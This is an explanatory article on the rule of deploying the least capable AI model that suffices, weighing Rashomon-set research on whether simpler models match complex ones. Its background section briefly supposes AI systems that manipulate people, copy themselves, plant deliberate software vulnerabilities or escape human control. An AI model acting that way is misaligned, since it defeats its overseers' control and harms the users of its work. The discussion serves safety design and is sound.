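# Using the least capable AI model that suffices: what the evidence on Rashomon sets supports

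## The rule and the claim it depends on

The least-capable-model rule is a proposed safety rule under which people choosing an AI model deploy the least capable one available that meets a stated performance requirement. Suppose a bank wants to forecast which borrowers will default. It could use an eight-line scorecard that a loan officer adds up by hand, a program that takes a vote among several hundred decision trees, or a large language model that can also write software and send messages. If all three forecast well enough for the bank's purpose, a bank following the rule would use the scorecard. The rule is based on a wider principle, capability minimisation, which holds that a system should be able to do no more than its task needs. Supporters of the rule hold that surplus capability, meaning anything a deployed model can do beyond its task, adds risk and little benefit.

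Versions of the rule appear in several publications. The plainest is the "principle of least intelligence" in the Delegation Risk Framework's *The Family of "Least X" Principles*, an online guide to building systems out of AI components. The principle would give each component only the cognitive capability its task requires. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues for lower-complexity models in many safety-critical settings because engineers can design safeguards around them more easily. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) recommends "technological parsimony" for police forces and other public services, meaning that an agency should prefer a narrow tool wherever one can address the problem and the agency has the data, methods and expertise to build it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for research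 into ways of matching a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of each use.

### The rule as an optimisation

Write m for a model, c(m) for its capability, U(m) for its performance on the task, and u₀ for the lowest performance the job can tolerate. The rule is then:

> minimise c(m) over the available models m, subject to U(m) ≥ u₀.

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, pose nearly the same problem for a single language model with an adjustable setting, g, that limits how much of the model's internal computation is available to each request. They look for the way of choosing g that minimizes its average while keeping the average task score at or above u₀. They choose g separately for each request, so a hard request can get more computation than an easy one, whereas the rule above makes one choice for the whole job.

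Someone has to fix u₀ before looking at the candidates, because a buyer who sets it at the score of the strongest model on the market has already chosen that model. The capability measure c(m) is a single number, but a model's abilities vary across tasks. If one model is better at chemistry and another at programming, someone has to decide how to weigh the two subjects before calling either model less capable.

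### Three premises

The argument for the rule assumes that a less capable model often suffices. Otherwise the constraint would usually exclude the small models, and the rule would select the large one. In support, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people commonly ask chat systems for simple facts, summaries and ideas, which seldom require the strongest model available. This describes what people ask for but doesn't measure how much worse a weaker model would do the same work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* qualifies its recommendation by conceding that in many cases an agency will find no viable narrow tool, because the training data is missing, the task is too new or development costs too much.

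The next premise is that surplus capability creates risk, because nobody can exploit an ability the model lacks or trigger it by accident. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, adds that limits can make an agent easier to trust. An employer may prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI system because the employer can be sure only that the human is unable to hack the employer's accounts. People can also trust one another partly because most of them are bad at controlling their facial expressions. Grace limits the point to dealings between agents and knows of no case in which a creature alone in the universe benefits from being less capable.

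The risk added by surplus capability depends on the system's other properties. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, risk generally rises with autonomy, generality and intelligence, and systems high in all three are the hardest to control. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be highly autonomous and highly intelligent in its domain, but it would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because it could do little besides drive. Extra driving skill would add almost none of that risk, whereas an equal gain in a system that is already general and autonomous might add more. A weaker model may also do harm by making more mistakes, and the requirement u₀ guards only against the mistakes that U counts.

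The last premise is that it is practical to measure capability, find the least capable model that suffices, and hold the deployed system to that level. Capability is easy to measure for a decision tree, since one can count the leaves, but harder for general-purpose models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. An estimate of c(m) for such a model is therefore likely to be too low, by an unknown amount.

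### Where the idea comes from

The rule comes from computer security. Multics, a system used at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1970s, let many people share one computer, so its designers had to decide what each person's programs could access. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) lists the project's design principles, including the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every privileged user should operate with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage an accident can do. It also means that fewer privileged programs interact, so people have more reason to believe that improper uses do not occur, and fewer programs to audit if they suspect misuse. Saltzer compared the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know".

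Multics had a mechanism to enforce the principle. Each stored segment of data had a list of the users who could access it, with separate permissions for reading, writing and executing, and the system checked every request against the list. A rule about what models are able to do has no such check, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's abilities or a way to deny them one by one. This difference is easy to miss because both fields use the word "capability". A year after Saltzer's article, Saltzer and Schroeder defined it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access a named object, whereas in AI safety it means an ability.

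Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, extended the idea from limiting a system's access to limiting its thinking. Arbital's *Minimality principle*, an entry in an online reference work, concerns the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to work across every domain. It argues that a slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous at that point, so the system should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents later AGIs from destroying the world. Here, a plan's danger depends on the thinking it requires of the AI, so a plan with few risky-looking physical actions could still count as dangerous if it made the system search for strategies across all domains at once. The suggested design confines routine searches to one domain and makes wider searches rare and visible to the programmers.

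Arbital's companion entry, *Limited AGI*, contains the main objection. An AI with tasks of limited scope may need only limited powers, but its skills can come from one general architecture. Such a system has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its builders cannot simply make it better at one than the other. More power is also useful for almost any goal, so the builders would have to prevent the system from increasing its own power.

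*Bounded AI might be viable*, written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, tries to describe what a successful limit would look like. It treats each capability as one dimension of a large space. Above one threshold, some combinations of capabilities deliver most of the benefits people want from superintelligence. Above a second, higher threshold, some would let a system have effects that humans can neither contain nor interrupt. Between the two there may be what Mateusz calls a Goldilocks zone, where systems would be strong in some skills and deliberately weak in others. An AI laboratory assistant that searches for drugs would need to understand the literature and design experiments, but it would have to lack the skill to manipulate people and the computer engineering skill to copy itself elsewhere. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already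 fits this description.

Mateusz groups this with older proposals, including Holden Karnofsky's "Tool AI" of 2012, which would recommend actions and leave humans to take them, and Eric Drexler's AI services, which deliver bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. The proposal leaves open whether the Goldilocks zone exists. In one of its examples, a software-writing agent must be good at software but unable to plant a deliberate vulnerability, and it is hard to see how a model could have the first ability without the second. Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" when the useful and harmful capabilities are this hard to separate, and says that such domains are common.

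### Four things one can minimise

Between them, these proposals minimise at least four different quantities, and a system can be low in one and high in another.

| What one reduces | How one might measure it | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of form | Leaves, terms or parameters in the model | One decision tree in place of several hundred |
| Ability | Range and difficulty of the tasks the model can do | A default forecaster in place of a language model |
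| Permission | Files, tools and accounts the model can reach | Reading loan applications without power to approve them |
| Time unsupervised | Steps or hours between human checks | An officer reviews each decision, not a monthly batch |

Saltzer's principle concerns permission. Despite its title, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) does too. Its method hides risky tools from an agent until the agent needs them and has authorisation, but leaves the underlying model as able as before. Arbital's entries and the bounded-AI proposal mainly concern ability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats ability and permission separately: a developer can narrow an agent's ability by training it on limited data for one task, and can then separately restrict its actions, for instance to driving a car.

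In the Delegation Risk Framework's example of mixing high and low settings, a component that writes code may need high intelligence, but it can run with read-only access and no memory between sessions, and a human can review everything it writes before use. A simple model can also have a good deal of power over a plant. A one-line rule that shuts a valve when pressure passes a limit does, though it is about as simple as a model can be.

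Complexity of form and ability are the easiest pair to confuse, because larger language models tend to be more able. The Delegation Risk Framework so uses the number of parameters as a stand-in for generality, and recommends a fine-tuned model of one billion parameters over one of 70 billion for simple classification. Other kinds of models can differ in complexity without differing much in ability. Replacing a forest of several hundred decision trees with a single tree trained on the same loan records makes the model much easier to read but removes almost no surplus ability, because both can only turn an application into a forecast.

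The main evidence that simpler models suffice comes from research on Rashomon sets. This research directly concerns complexity of form, comparing models that perform the same prediction task but differ in how intricate they are. Applying its findings to a model's ability, let alone to its permissions or supervision, requires further argument.

### Rashomon sets and ratios

A learning method takes data and picks one model from a stock of candidates. The stock is the hypothesis space: all decision trees of a given depth, for example, or a mixture of linear functions, polynomials and other kinds. To compare candidates one needs a loss, a number for how bad a single prediction is. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss over the records used in training is the training error,

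> L̂(f) = (1/n) Σ φ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, n the number of records, xᵢ and yᵢ the inputs and outcome of record i, and φ the loss. The bank cares about something else, the true error L(f): the expected loss on new cases drawn from the same source as the old ones. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has all the cases.

The two errors can differ greatly. A model with enough freedom could memorise 2,000 past loans, with a training error of zero, yet forecast new loans no better than a coin toss. This is called overfitting. The usual protection is to score the model only on records it wasn't trained on, either by setting some aside as a test set or by holding out each slice of the data in turn (cross-validation).

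In 2022 Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, gave the definitions that most of the later work uses. Let F be the hypothesis space, f̂ the model in it with the lowest training error, and θ ≥ 0 the tolerance, which they call the Rashomon parameter. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within θ of the lowest:

> R̂set(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

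The Rashomon ratio is the share of the hypothesis space that lies in this set. When the space has a finite number of models and all count equally,

> Rashomon ratio = |R̂set(F, θ)| / |F|,

where the bars mean "number of models in". For a continuous space, volumes take the place of counts.

Suppose a hypothesis space contains 1,000 models, and the best one gets 10% of the training cases wrong. With a tolerance of one percentage point, every model with an error of 11% or less qualifies. If 40 models qualify, the ratio is 40/1,000, or 4%. Knowing that 40 models qualify doesn't tell us whether any of them is simple. The ratio also depends on how many bad models the space contains. Adding 1,000 models with errors above 11% lowers it to 2%, even though the same 40 models still qualify.

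If U is accuracy on the training cases and u₀ is 89%, the 40 models are exactly the ones that satisfy the rule's constraint. If c counts leaves or terms, the rule picks the simplest member of the Rashomon set. But the set's tolerance is measured from the best model in the space, whereas u₀ depends on what the job requires. A bank that needs 95% accuracy has no acceptable model here, however many models perform almost as well as the best one, and a bank that needs only 80% may have far more than 40. The job also involves new cases, while the set is defined by training error. Semenova and colleagues define a "true" Rashomon set using the true error, but point out that nobody can explore it in practice.

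### Breiman's two lessons

The name predates these definitions. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, took it from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses to an incident report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example was a search for the best five-variable regression equation from 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the equations fit within 1% of the best. Each one leads to a different conclusion about which variables matter.

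Breiman saw the same thing in more flexible models. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions of about equal quality. He meant this as a warning to statisticians who infer causes from a well-fitting equation, since another equation with a different explanation would often have fitted just as well.

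He did not conclude that one of the many good models was likely to be simple. In the same article he compared single trees, grown by CART, a method he had helped to invent, with random forests, which take a vote among many trees. The forest had the lower test error on all ten data sets, but the margin varied widely. For diabetes the forest erred on 24.2% of cases and the tree on 25.3%, while for recognising printed letters the forest erred on 3.4% and the tree on 12.4%. On a data set called Shuttle, the tree made about nine times as many errors as the forest, but that amounted to roughly nine mistakes versus one across 14,500 test cases. If a model's test error may be up to two percentage points higher than the forest's, the single tree is good enough for diabetes and Shuttle but not for the other eight data sets.

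Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and he gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote, and he called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. But his comparison tested only the trees that CART found, which may not be the best trees that exist. Rudin (2025) makes this point as part of her reply to him in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

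Breiman's 140,000 competing equations all had five variables, so finding many good ones among them could not show that a simpler kind of model would match a more complex kind. Semenova and colleagues addressed this gap with the hypothesis that when the Rashomon set of a complex hypothesis space is large, it probably contains a simple model.

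## Testing whether a simpler model is likely to exist

Finding the most accurate model of a simple kind is often harder than training a complex one. Finding the best short decision tree, rule list or whole-number scorecard is typically NP-hard, so no known method reliably finishes large cases in a reasonable time. A bank that already has an accurate forest of several hundred trees may see no reason to search for a simpler model when the search might fail. Semenova and colleagues wanted a way to tell in advance whether the search was worthwhile. They proved three theorems about when good simple models exist and tried a quick check on 38 datasets.

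The theorems compare a complex hypothesis space, F₂, with a simple one, F₁, where every model in F₁ also belongs to F₂. For example, F₂ might contain every weighted sum of a borrower's details, and F₁ only the scorecards, which use a few details and whole-number points.

### If one good simple model exists

Theorem 5 assumes that at least one simple model lies in the true Rashomon set of F₂, with a tolerance of γ. Nobody needs to know which simple model this is. The theorem concerns f̂₁, the simple model with the lowest training error, which one can find by searching F₁. With probability at least 1 − ε,

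> L(f₂\*) − b√[(ln|F₁| + ln(2/ε)) / 2n] ≤ L̂(f̂₁) ≤ L(f₂\*) + γ + b√[ln(1/ε) / 2n],

where f₂\* is the complex model with the lowest true error, b is the largest possible loss on one case (1 when the loss counts mistakes) and n is the number of training records.

The right-hand side holds because the good simple model should do about as well on the training records as on new cases, and f̂₁ has the lowest training error of all the simple models. The left-hand side includes an allowance for chance, because the model with the lowest training error out of many may fit the training records better than it will fit new ones. This allowance grows only logarithmically with the number of simple models.

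Suppose the bank has 10,000 past loans and 100,000 possible scorecards. Suppose also that the best complex model would misjudge 10% of new loans, and some scorecard would misjudge at most 11%. With ε at 0.01, the left-hand allowance is 2.9 percentage points and the right-hand one is 1.5. The winning scorecard's training error should then fall between 7.1% and 12.5%, and its error on new loans should be at most 15.4%. With a million past loans, the limit on its new-loan error drops to 11.4%. So "nearly as good" depends on how much data the bank has as well as on γ.

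The theorem assumes most of what the bank wants to know. Nobody can check the assumption, because it concerns true errors, but Semenova and colleagues think the possibility that it holds may still encourage people to search the simple space. The left-hand inequality doesn't need the assumption. Once the bank has found a scorecard with a low training error, it can add the allowance to that error to get an upper bound on the scorecard's error on new loans, whatever the size of the Rashomon set.

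### A random draw of simple models

Theorem 6 replaces the assumption with a condition on the Rashomon ratio. It supposes that someone forms F₁ by drawing models at random from F₂. If R is the true Rashomon ratio of F₂, a single draw misses the Rashomon set with probability 1 − R, and all |F₁| draws miss it with probability at most (1 − R)^|F₁|. To keep this probability at or below ε, the ratio must satisfy

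> R ≥ 1 − ε^(1/|F₁|).

The conclusion of Theorem 5 then holds with probability at least (1 − ε)², because either the draw of models or the draw of data can fail. For an overall probability of 99%, ε has to be about 0.005. With 100,000 simple models, the ratio must then be at least 0.0053%, and at that ratio the draw contains 5.3 good models on average. The minimum ratio is 0.053% with 10,000 simple models and 0.53% with 1,000. When the ratio is small, the number of simple models needed is roughly 5.3 divided by the ratio.

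A requirement of 0.0053% sounds easy to meet, since it allows more than 99.99% of the complex models to be bad. Whether real datasets meet it has to be measured, and Semenova and colleagues measured ratios on 38 of them.

### The ratios measured on real data

The datasets came from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection for comparing algorithms. They had 3 to 784 input columns and included credit-card defaults, congressional votes, mushrooms and handwritten digits. The researchers turned each task into a choice between two outcomes. For F₂ they took every model that any of five algorithms could return. The five were CART and random forests, the methods Breiman had compared; logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability; gradient-boosted trees, which are many small trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors so far; and support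 vector machines with a kernel that lets them draw curved boundaries between the outcomes.

Nobody can measure the Rashomon set of such a mixed space directly, so Semenova and colleagues used decision trees of depth seven as a stand-in. A full tree of this depth has 128 leaves, each labelled with one of the two outcomes. They counted a tree as good if its training error was within five percentage points of the lowest error any of the five algorithms achieved.

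A tree with random labels on its leaves would almost never be good, so the researchers chose only the splits at random and used the training records to label the leaves. They drew 250,000 trees this way for each fold of the data, with five or ten folds per dataset. To correct for having chosen the labels, they gave each tree a weight of (1/2)¹²⁸, or about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹, because there are 2¹²⁸ ways to label 128 leaves and each sampled tree uses only one of them. The estimated ratio is the share of sampled trees that are good, multiplied by this weight.

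So the estimate cannot exceed 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷ %, even if every sampled tree is good. It reached this maximum for three datasets, on credit-card default, student admissions and patient survival. For any other dataset, dividing the reported ratio by the maximum gives the share of sampled trees that were good. The table lists this share for seven datasets, along with the result of applying the formula from Theorem 6 to each.

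| Dataset | Reported ratio | Sampled trees that qualified | Simple models Theorem 6 would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 100% | 1.8 × 10³⁹ |
| Voting | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 75% | 2.4 × 10³⁹ |
| HTRU_2 (pulsars) | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 59% | 3.0 × 10³⁹ |
| Mammographic Masses | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁷ % | 47% | 3.9 × 10³⁹ |
| MNIST 0-1 (digits) | 1.1 × 10⁻³⁸ % | 3.6% | 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Banknote | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴¹ % | 0.03% | 5.9 × 10⁴² |
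| MNIST 4-9 (digits) | below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² % | none found | more than 4.5 × 10⁴⁴ |

Semenova and colleagues call a ratio large if it is on the order of 10⁻³⁷ % or 10⁻³⁸ %, and small if it is on the order of 10⁻⁴⁰ % or less. By this standard, 15 of the 38 datasets have large ratios, 16 have small ones and seven lie in between. For 13 datasets the ratio was too small to measure. Even the largest ratio is about 34 orders of magnitude below the 0.0053% that Theorem 6 requires for 100,000 simple models, so "large" only means large compared with the other datasets.

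No practical class of simple models has anywhere near 10³⁹ members. The 16 yes-or-no inputs in the Voting data allow at most about 7 × 10¹⁰ different trees of depth three. If these trees were drawn at random from the larger space, the chance that even one was good would be less than one in 10²⁷. Yet the two simpler methods, logistic regression and CART, did about as well on the Voting data as the other three.

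Semenova and colleagues call the random draw "artificial" and say nobody would choose simple models that way, so this mismatch doesn't refute them. They use it because it scatters simple models fairly evenly through the complex space, which might resemble how real simple classes are distributed there. The Voting result suggests that real simple classes are much better placed in that space than a random draw. Most depth-seven trees have arbitrary labels on most of their leaves, whereas even a crude procedure for growing a small tree assigns labels that fit the data.

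But none of the ratios the researchers measured in the 38 datasets meets the theorem's condition for any realistic number of simple models. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect or to doubt that a simple model exists for any of these datasets.

The absolute values also depend heavily on how they are measured. The estimate counts only one labelling for each set of splits, although others may be just as good. Suppose half of a tree's 128 leaves contain no training records, which could easily happen with the 306 records of the survival dataset. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to label those 64 leaves, and all give the same training error. If this were true of every tree, and all of the trees were good, the ratio would be at least 5 × 10⁻²⁰ instead of 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Theorem 6 would still require about 10²⁰ simple models. Semenova and colleagues say that a different sampling scheme could give different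 sizes, and they use the ratios only to compare datasets.

Even these comparisons can mislead, because the ratio can change while the available simple models stay the same. The researchers took a breast cancer dataset, kept its six most useful columns and added columns of noise. The ratio fell because the noise columns added useless trees to the space. When they added duplicates of useful columns to the full dataset, the ratio rose, although the duplicates contained no new information.

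In a recent survey, *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) writes that Semenova and colleagues measured ratios above 10% across benchmark datasets, and infers that simple alternatives are highly probable. The published paper reports no such ratios. The error matters because at a ratio of 10%, Theorem 6 would need only 51 simple models, and almost any simple class would meet that requirement.

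### Ratios in infinite spaces

Theorems 5 and 6 cover finite spaces, the main setting for research on Rashomon sets according to *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026). Many ordinary models have coefficients that can take any value, which makes their space infinite. In *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, Coupkova and Boutin (2024) extend both theorems to infinite spaces. In Theorem 5, they replace the number of simple models with a measure of how flexibly the simple class can label data. In Theorem 6, they draw models independently from a chosen probability distribution, and the ratio becomes the probability that a drawn model is good.

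The Rashomon ratio depends on the distribution from which models are drawn, and Coupkova and Boutin say that the choice of distribution is largely arbitrary. Concentrating the draws on promising models gives a higher ratio from the same data.

In their main example, the cases form two bell-shaped clusters of equal spread, separated by a straight cut. Multiplying all of a cut's coefficients by the same positive number doesn't change its predictions, so each cut corresponds to a point on a sphere, from which one can draw points evenly. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the lowest ratio they found as they moved the clusters apart was about 36% for one input and 18% for two. For ten inputs it was about 0.1%, but they estimated this from only 1,000 draws and allowed for an error of up to five percentage points, so it shows little more than that the ratio is small.

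The arithmetic of Theorem 6 works well in these low-dimensional problems. When the clusters were five standard deviations apart on a single input, about 58% of random cuts were good. Allowing for sampling error, seven random cuts give a 99% chance of including a good one. For a small neural network that tells two kinds of iris apart, Coupkova and Boutin calculate a lower bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ on the Rashomon ratio, with a tolerance of 0.11. At that ratio, it would take about 460 million random draws to have a 90% chance of finding a good network.

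These ratios are far higher than those on the UCI data, but Coupkova and Boutin warn that they come from a very different set-up, with a toy problem, a looser tolerance and a much smaller family of models. Their aim was to reduce the amount of training, not to find simpler models. A cut drawn at random has the same form as any other cut, so the bank can't use these results to judge whether a scorecard can replace its forest.

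### The covering argument

Theorem 7 replaces the random draw with the assumption that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, where distance measures how much the two models' predictions differ. In this case, the simple class "covers" the good models. The theorem also requires the loss to be K-Lipschitz, which means that changing a model's predictions by a distance δ changes the loss on any case by at most Kδ.

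Under these assumptions the existence of a good simple model follows in one step. The best complex model, f̂, is itself a good model, so there is some simple model f₁ within δ of it, and

> L̂(f₁) ≤ L̂(f̂) + Kδ.

If Kδ is no larger than the tolerance θ, f₁ belongs to the Rashomon set. Suppose the bank forecasts each applicant's probability of default, and the loss is the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for a default, 0 for repayment). The best complex model has an average loss of 0.20, and some scorecard gives every applicant a forecast within 0.03 of that model's. Here K is 1, so the scorecard's average loss is at most 0.23. This bound would hold even if the best complex model were the only good one.

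The size of the Rashomon set therefore affects the minimum number of simple models, but not whether one exists. In Theorem 7, the size is measured by a packing number, the largest number of models one can pick from the set so that every two are more than 2δ apart. Each picked model has a simple model within δ of it, and no simple model can be that close to two picked models, so there are at least as many simple models as picked ones. If the bank can pick 50 complex models with losses of at most 0.22, each more than 0.06 from all the others, there must be at least 50 different scorecards with losses of at most 0.25.

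The limit of 0.22 in this example allows for a possible increase in loss when the scorecard replaces the complex model. The published proof does not include such a margin, so a model at the edge of the Rashomon set could have a simple neighbour that exceeds the tolerance by up to Kδ. The later paper *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by placing whole balls of radius δ inside the set. The smoothness condition also rules out the simplest loss, which counts right and wrong answers, because a tiny change in a forecast near the cut-off can make a right answer wrong. The experiment on the 38 datasets used that loss, so Theorem 7 doesn't directly apply to its results.

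The theorem's usefulness for a real problem depends on how small δ can be while F₁ stays simple. Semenova and colleagues list known results on how well one kind of function approximates another, including one for step functions, the kind a decision tree computes. When a step function with N steps approximates a smooth function of d inputs, the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving the bound therefore takes 2^d times as many steps, which is twice as many for one input, 1,024 times as many for ten and about 8.4 million times as many for 23. A tree with millions of leaves isn't simple, so this guarantee doesn't help when there are many inputs.

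For some functions, no small tree approximates the outcome well. Suppose the outcome is 1 when an odd number of 20 yes-or-no inputs are "yes", and all combinations are equally common. A complex model could compute this outcome perfectly, but a tree that checks only 19 of the inputs on each path is right exactly half the time, because the unchecked input always decides the answer.

Rudin and colleagues argue that the covering assumption is reasonable for the models people use. They say sparse trees cover deeper trees, especially if the deeper ones are kept shallow enough to avoid overfitting. They also cite a proof that a single, deeper tree can exactly reproduce any boosted set of trees. But that tree may be very deep, and the proof doesn't establish whether a short tree would come close. They also accept that the Rashomon set can be extremely small, for instance when a complicated function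 produces the outcomes without noise.

The covering assumption requires every good complex model to have a simple neighbour, though one such neighbour would be enough for the bank. A simple model may therefore exist even where the assumption fails, but the theorem cannot then be used to predict it. Semenova's dissertation, *In Pursuit of Simplicity* (2024), describes the wider research programme as formally showing that many datasets in high-stakes fields have no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Theorems 5 to 7 show this only for datasets that meet their assumptions, and one has to find out from the data whether a particular dataset does.

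### Running several unlike algorithms

Measuring the Rashomon set is rarely a practical way to test whether a simpler model is likely to exist. Even for sparse decision trees, computing the whole set takes immense amounts of memory and time, as Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) note in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, which presents a faster approximation. Semenova and colleagues therefore looked for an indirect sign of a large set and found one in the scores of the five algorithms.

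Across the 38 datasets, whenever the ratio was large, the five algorithms' training accuracies were within about five points of one another. On these datasets, each algorithm's test accuracy was also within about five points of its training accuracy.

Part of this agreement comes from how the experiment defined a good tree, which was any tree within five points of the best training accuracy. On the Voting data, three-quarters of the trees with randomly chosen splits met that standard, so CART, which chooses its splits deliberately, was unlikely to fall far behind. The result is more informative for datasets like MNIST 0-1, where fewer than 4% of the sampled trees were good and the algorithms still agreed.

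The practical advice is therefore to run several different kinds of algorithms before searching for a simple model. If they score about the same, and do about as well on held-out data as on the training data, the search is likely to succeed. If their scores differ, Semenova and colleagues suggest that the researcher might choose a more complex kind of model that performs better without overfitting.

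Rudin and colleagues give an example close to the bank's problem. For a competition on explaining opaque models, the credit-scoring company FICO released a dataset with 23 facts about each borrower's credit history. The organisers believed that no model could be both accurate and interpretable on this data. Seven algorithms predicted default with test accuracies from 69.7% (a random forest) to 73.8% (an interpretable two-layer risk model). Logistic regression reached 73.1% and an eight-layer neural network 72.2%. Each score was uncertain by about two to three percentage points, so the differences mean little. A search then found a decision tree with seven leaves and an accuracy of about 72%. With 23 inputs, the guarantee for step functions would have given no reason to expect such a small tree.

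Agreement between algorithms doesn't prove that the Rashomon ratio is large. On the Banknote data (identifying genuine banknotes) and MNIST 4-9 (telling handwritten 4s from 9s), the algorithms were highly accurate and generalised well. Yet only about 0.03% of the sampled trees were good for Banknote, and none were for MNIST 4-9. Semenova and colleagues suggest that plentiful data or good input columns can also make algorithms generalise, and that irrelevant columns or a badly chosen hypothesis space can make a ratio look too small.

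For someone applying the least-capable-model rule, this failure matters less than it seems. The bank wants a simple model, and the ratio is only indirect evidence of whether one exists. Banknote has four inputs, so a logistic regression needs only five coefficients, and it was one of the models that did well. The advice to look for a simple model was therefore right even though the ratio was small. Much of the test's value comes from including simple methods in the comparison, because if one of them matches the forest, the bank already has a candidate. Agreement among three complex algorithms would be much weaker evidence that a simple model exists.

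The test can also be misleadingly encouraging when one outcome is rare. If 4% of borrowers default, a forecast that everyone will repay is right 96% of the time. All algorithms that do at least this well will have accuracies within four points of each other, so they will appear to agree even if some have learned nothing about who defaults. The same effect can also raise a measured ratio to its maximum. When each leaf predicts the more common outcome among its training records, no tree can do worse on those records than a constant guess. If the constant guess is within five points of the best model, every sampled tree will count as good. The bank can guard against this by including the constant guess in its comparison and choosing a performance measure that gives enough weight to missed defaults.

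A margin of five points may be too generous. It treats a model that errs on 6% of cases as equal to one that errs on 1%, though the first makes six times as many mistakes. The bank still has to check whether the simple model meets the bank's own requirement, u₀.

When the algorithms disagree, a simple model may still exist. The five algorithms' results varied widely on Monks-2 (an artificial puzzle) and Eye State (which uses brain recordings to tell whether a person's eyes are open), and the ratios were too small to measure. The theorems don't guarantee a simple model for such data. As with Breiman's comparison, a poor score from CART doesn't rule out a better small tree.

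One can also compare simpler and more complex versions of the same kind of model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) did this in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, an earlier version of the same work, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. As the models grew more complex, the best training error at first fell while the ratio rose or stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the ratio began to fall. They saw this pattern in all 52 datasets (38 classification and 14 regression). The turning point, which they call the Rashomon elbow, was often a good place to stop adding complexity. For the bank, it would show roughly the depth at which a tree's fit stops improving, but not whether another kind of model would do better.

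These checks are more useful when the search they might save would take longer. The seven-leaf tree for the FICO data took 8.1 seconds to find, so for a table of that size, the bank could skip the preliminary test and look for the simple model directly.

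## Telling which tasks the evidence covers

Comparing several algorithms requires a dataset, so it would be useful to know beforehand, from the nature of a task, whether a simple model is likely to do it well. The main theory on this concerns noisy tasks, in which the same inputs can have different outcomes. For example, two borrowers with identical records may fare differently because one falls ill. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that such noise favours simple models, both in theory and in practice.

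### How noise narrows the gap between models

Suppose that a complex model misjudges 10% of borrowers and a simple one misjudges 15%. Now flip each borrower's outcome at random with probability ρ. A model with error L is then wrong in two situations: it was wrong before and the outcome stayed the same, or it was right before and the outcome flipped. Its new error is

> (1 − ρ)L + ρ(1 − L) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L.

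With ρ at 20%, the complex model's error rises to 26% and the simple model's to 29%, which narrows the gap from five points to three. If the tolerance is four points, the flips bring the simple model into the Rashomon set. Flips multiply every gap by 1 − 2ρ, so if the tolerance is fixed, every model already in the set stays in it and others may enter.

Semenova and colleagues proved in 2022 that random flips cannot shrink the true Rashomon set. They thought the set might not grow either, because flips should raise every good model's error by the same amount. This reason isn't quite right, since in the example the complex model's error rises by 16 points and the simple model's by 14. The set stays the same only if no model lies in the newly admitted range.

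The cause of the flips determines what the narrower gap means for the bank. If they represent chance events in borrowers' lives, the two models' error rates will really differ by three points. If they are clerical errors, choosing the simple model still lowers the bank's accuracy by five points, even though its records show a difference of only three.

According to the 2023 paper, real datasets reportedly have between 8.0% and 38.5% label noise. A five-point gap would shrink to 4.2 points at the lowest rate and 1.2 points at the highest. Semenova and colleagues suspect that much of the noise combines bell-shaped variation with random mistakes such as clerical errors, but they don't break the range down by type of data, so the bank can't tell from it how much of the noise in its own records is due to chance.

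### From noise to a simpler class of models

The narrowing of the gap doesn't depend on how much data the bank has. The 2023 paper describes another effect that does depend on the amount of data, and it works through the choices analysts make when they train models.

It begins with the variance of the loss, which measures how much the loss differs from case to case. When the loss counts mistakes, a model with error L has variance L(1 − L). In the example, flipping 20% of the outcomes raises the complex model's variance from 0.09 to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance rises with uniform flips, flips that are more likely for some cases than others, and noise near the boundary between the two outcomes.

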